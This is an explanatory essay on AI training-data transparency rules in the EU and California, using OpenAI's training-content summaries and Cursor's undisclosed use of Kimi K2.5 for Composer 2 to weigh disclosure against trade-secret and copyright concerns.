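Under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, must provide information to three audiences. They must publish a summary of the training content, using a template the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies that build products on the model must receive documentation that includes the type and origin of the training data. The Commission's AI Office can request fuller technical documentation, which also covers the design, training methods and computing power. Developers who release a model under a free and open licence generally need only publish the summary and have a copyright policy, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk.

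These duties began in August 2025 for new models. The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to demand information, order corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, and the first version of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, though GPT-5.2 had been available since the previous December. The timing suggests that the prospect of fines mattered more to OpenAI than the duty alone.

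OpenAI was on time with the summary for its next major model. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, the day before the model went on the EU market. Because OpenAI answered both California and the EU, comparing the two documents shows how much a company's disclosure depends on the questions it is asked.

| | OpenAI's California summary | OpenAI's EU summary for GPT-6 Astra |
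|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | All its public systems | One model and its later releases |
| Base model | Not mentioned | "Not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model" |
| Amount of data | "Trillions of tokens" | More than 10 trillion text tokens, 1 billion images, and 1 million hours each of audio and video |
| Public datasets named | None | Common Crawl |
| Websites crawled | Not mentioned | Categories, such as patent repositories and government resources |
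| Models that generated synthetic data | Not named | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and unnamed others |
| Start of data collection | About 2018 | About March 2013, for crawled data |

The EU form elicited more information because it has separate fields for different facts. A developer that must fill in a "Model dependencies" field has to write something about the base model, even if only that there isn't one. The names of the three GPT-5 models are also useful. If researchers found that GPT-5.5 passed on a hidden trait, they would know to test GPT-6 Astra, even though the "Model dependencies" answer alone would suggest that GPT-6 Astra had no predecessors.

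But OpenAI did not answer everything on the form precisely. The Commission's template asks larger developers to list the top 10% of the domain names they crawled, by amount of content. OpenAI gave only categories. When asked whether it had signed commercial licences with rightsholders, it ticked "other" instead of "yes" or "no" and described its partnerships. It also did not name the third-party models it used to generate data.

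The only dataset the summary names is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that regularly publishes new collections. OpenAI does not state which collections it used, so if someone discovered poisoned documents in one collection, nobody outside the company could tell from the summary whether GPT-6 Astra was trained on them.

The difference in dates is puzzling too. OpenAI was founded in 2015, so the crawled pages from 2013 must have come from someone else's archive or be dated earlier for some other reason. The start date in the California summary may be when OpenAI itself began collecting. Both statements could be true, but a reader has to guess why the dates differ.

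Most fine-tunes will not have an EU summary. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest treating a company that modifies a model as the developer of a new one only if its own training used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Brackwater did far less training than that, so it would not have to answer the EU's best question about lineage, in the field where it would name Corvid.

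### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Cursor, which makes a popular program for writing software with AI, launched a coding model called Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. The company did not mention that it had built the model from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

The base model of Cursor's Composer 2 stayed secret for a few hours. Intelligibberish's *Cursor's Composer 2 Beats Claude on Coding* (2026) reports that a developer named Fynn inspected Cursor's network traffic and found the model's internal name in plain text. *Cursor's Kimi K2.5 Disclosure Miss, Explained* gives that name as `accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`. Anysphere is the company that makes Cursor, and "rl" presumably stands for reinforcement learning, a form of further training. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Moonshot's own employees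 with the discovery, so more than one person may have noticed.

Cursor confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Moonshot's Kimi technology. Its vice-president Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computing power used for the final model had gone into the base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). Co-founder Aman Sanger said it had been "a mistake not to disclose the base model from the start".

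The omission might also have broken Moonshot's licence. Kimi K2.5 has a modified MIT licence that requires a company with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to "prominently display 'Kimi K2.5'" in its user interface. Cursor's interface displayed only "Composer 2".

On 20 March Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, and stated that Cursor used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". A model's owner can license it to one customer on different terms, so the display condition may not have applied to Cursor. Neither company's statement gives the terms of the partnership, so it is unclear whether the condition applied. An AI BOM that copied the public licence from Kimi's web page could therefore have misstated Cursor's obligations.

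The case shows how weak the existing duties were. AB 2013 was already in force, but Cursor could have covered all twelve required topics without mentioning Kimi. The EU form would have been more useful. If Robinson's figure is right, Cursor used about three times as much computing power for further training as went into the base model, far above the Commission's threshold of one third. Cursor would then probably count as the developer of a new general-purpose model and have to name Kimi under "Model dependencies". But in March the Commission could not yet fine anyone for omitting this information.

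Without the leaked name, a customer would have had trouble learning that Composer 2 was built on Kimi. Composer 2 is a hosted model, so outsiders could have compared only its answers with Kimi's, and only if they already suspected Kimi. Cursor could have removed the clue by giving the model a different internal name.

The omission could matter to a buyer for reasons besides security. GSA's March draft would have barred contractors from using products with a Chinese base model. The final clause does not exempt models like Kimi, whose developers publish weights but not training data, from its foreign-control terms. A contractor who knew only the name "Composer 2" would not have known there was anything to check.

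### Trade secrets and copyright

Developers' objection to disclosure is strongest for detailed descriptions of training data. xAI argues that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", and that even a partial account of sources could show rivals what to collect. This is plausible, because a developer may spend a lot of money finding out which data improve a model, and a competitor could learn the same thing for free by reading the disclosure.

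Some of the replies are weaker than they sound. CAIDP, an advocacy group, points out in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that xAI obtained much of its data from other people and now claims it as proprietary, but a company can have a trade secret in its selection of material even when every item is public. OpenAI has complied with the law without visible harm, but that also proves little because its summary contains nothing a competitor could use.

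California's better reply is that xAI never identified a specific secret that the statute would make it publish. The law requires a general description, and companies can give ranges for the amount of data. One commercial developer earned full marks for this kind of disclosure in the transparency index, but this does not show that disclosure would be harmless to every company.

The objection is weakest for the base model. Cursor would have revealed little about its own training by naming Kimi, which anyone could download. A rival might have learned that Kimi was a good starting point, but not how to turn it into Composer 2. Companies may prefer to keep quiet because customers will be less impressed or will avoid a Chinese model, but customers have the same reasons to want the information. The base model is also the entry a hospital needs most when someone reports a flaw in a model.

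Copyright gives developers another reason not to disclose their training data. A company that names the books or images it used tells their owners whom to sue, and it may face expensive lawsuits even if courts eventually rule that its use was legal. In December 2025, an OpenAI representative asked California lawmakers not to make developers tell copyright holders whether their works were in the training data (Wu, 2025, *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus*). The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025), as introduced, would have required developers to do so and let owners who did not receive the required list or notice sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

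Rightsholders reply that they cannot defend or license their work without knowing who uses it. The general summaries do little to help them. Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok, xAI's chatbot, learned from one of her drawings. AB 2013 might give her a dataset and a range of dates to investigate, but it does not entitle her to a searchable list of works. If a court ordered the developer to produce its records, she would still get her answer, only later, but she would have to sue first.

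Buyers who care about security rarely need a list of every book, but they need to know the exact version of each dataset and have a way to find out whether it contains a source that someone has reported as poisoned. A developer could answer that question without publishing its entire collection.

### Public or confidential disclosure

Keeping a list confidential reduces both risks, but also limits who can act on it.

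| Who receives the list | Remaining risk to the developer | Who can search it after a flaw becomes known |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Rivals and potential plaintiffs can read it | Anyone |
| A customer, under contract | The customer may copy the product or pass the list on | That customer |
| A regulator | A leak, or an order from a court | Only the regulator, unless it warns others |

The Army's contractors objected to providing AI BOMs even though the public would not have seen them. They were worried about the Army itself, which planned to retrain models and also hired their competitors. A promise of confidentiality from the Army is therefore less reassuring than one from a regulator that builds and buys nothing comparable. FDA has received manufacturers' SBOMs on confidential terms since 2023, which suggests that companies will accept confidential disclosure when they cannot sell without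 it.

The EU's confidential documentation could do more for security than its public summaries, because it is supposed to describe the origin of the data in more detail. However, the AI Office receives this documentation only when it asks, so it does not automatically have a searchable collection covering all models. If someone reported a trigger in Corvid, officials would have to work out which developers to ask, and many companies that fine-tune models would have no duty to give them documentation. A company that builds on a model can get documentation from the developer, but if the model is openly licensed, as Corvid might be, the company may get only the public summary.

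Public disclosure, unlike a confidential file, lets outsiders find mistakes. For example, anyone can compare OpenAI's two dates for the start of its data collection and ask about the difference. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief supporting California, argues that the companies that build AI systems control nearly all the information about them, and that users need some of it to make decisions as consumers and citizens. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which also supports the state, has the backing of 28 scholars and civil society groups.

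A developer could publish the names and versions of its base and teacher models, and give dataset details only to a regulator or to customers who agree not to share them. A customer could then look up Corvid immediately and ask further questions about the data if necessary. Cursor's admission suggests that naming these models publicly does a company little harm, since Moonshot congratulated Cursor the day after the launch and the two remained partners.
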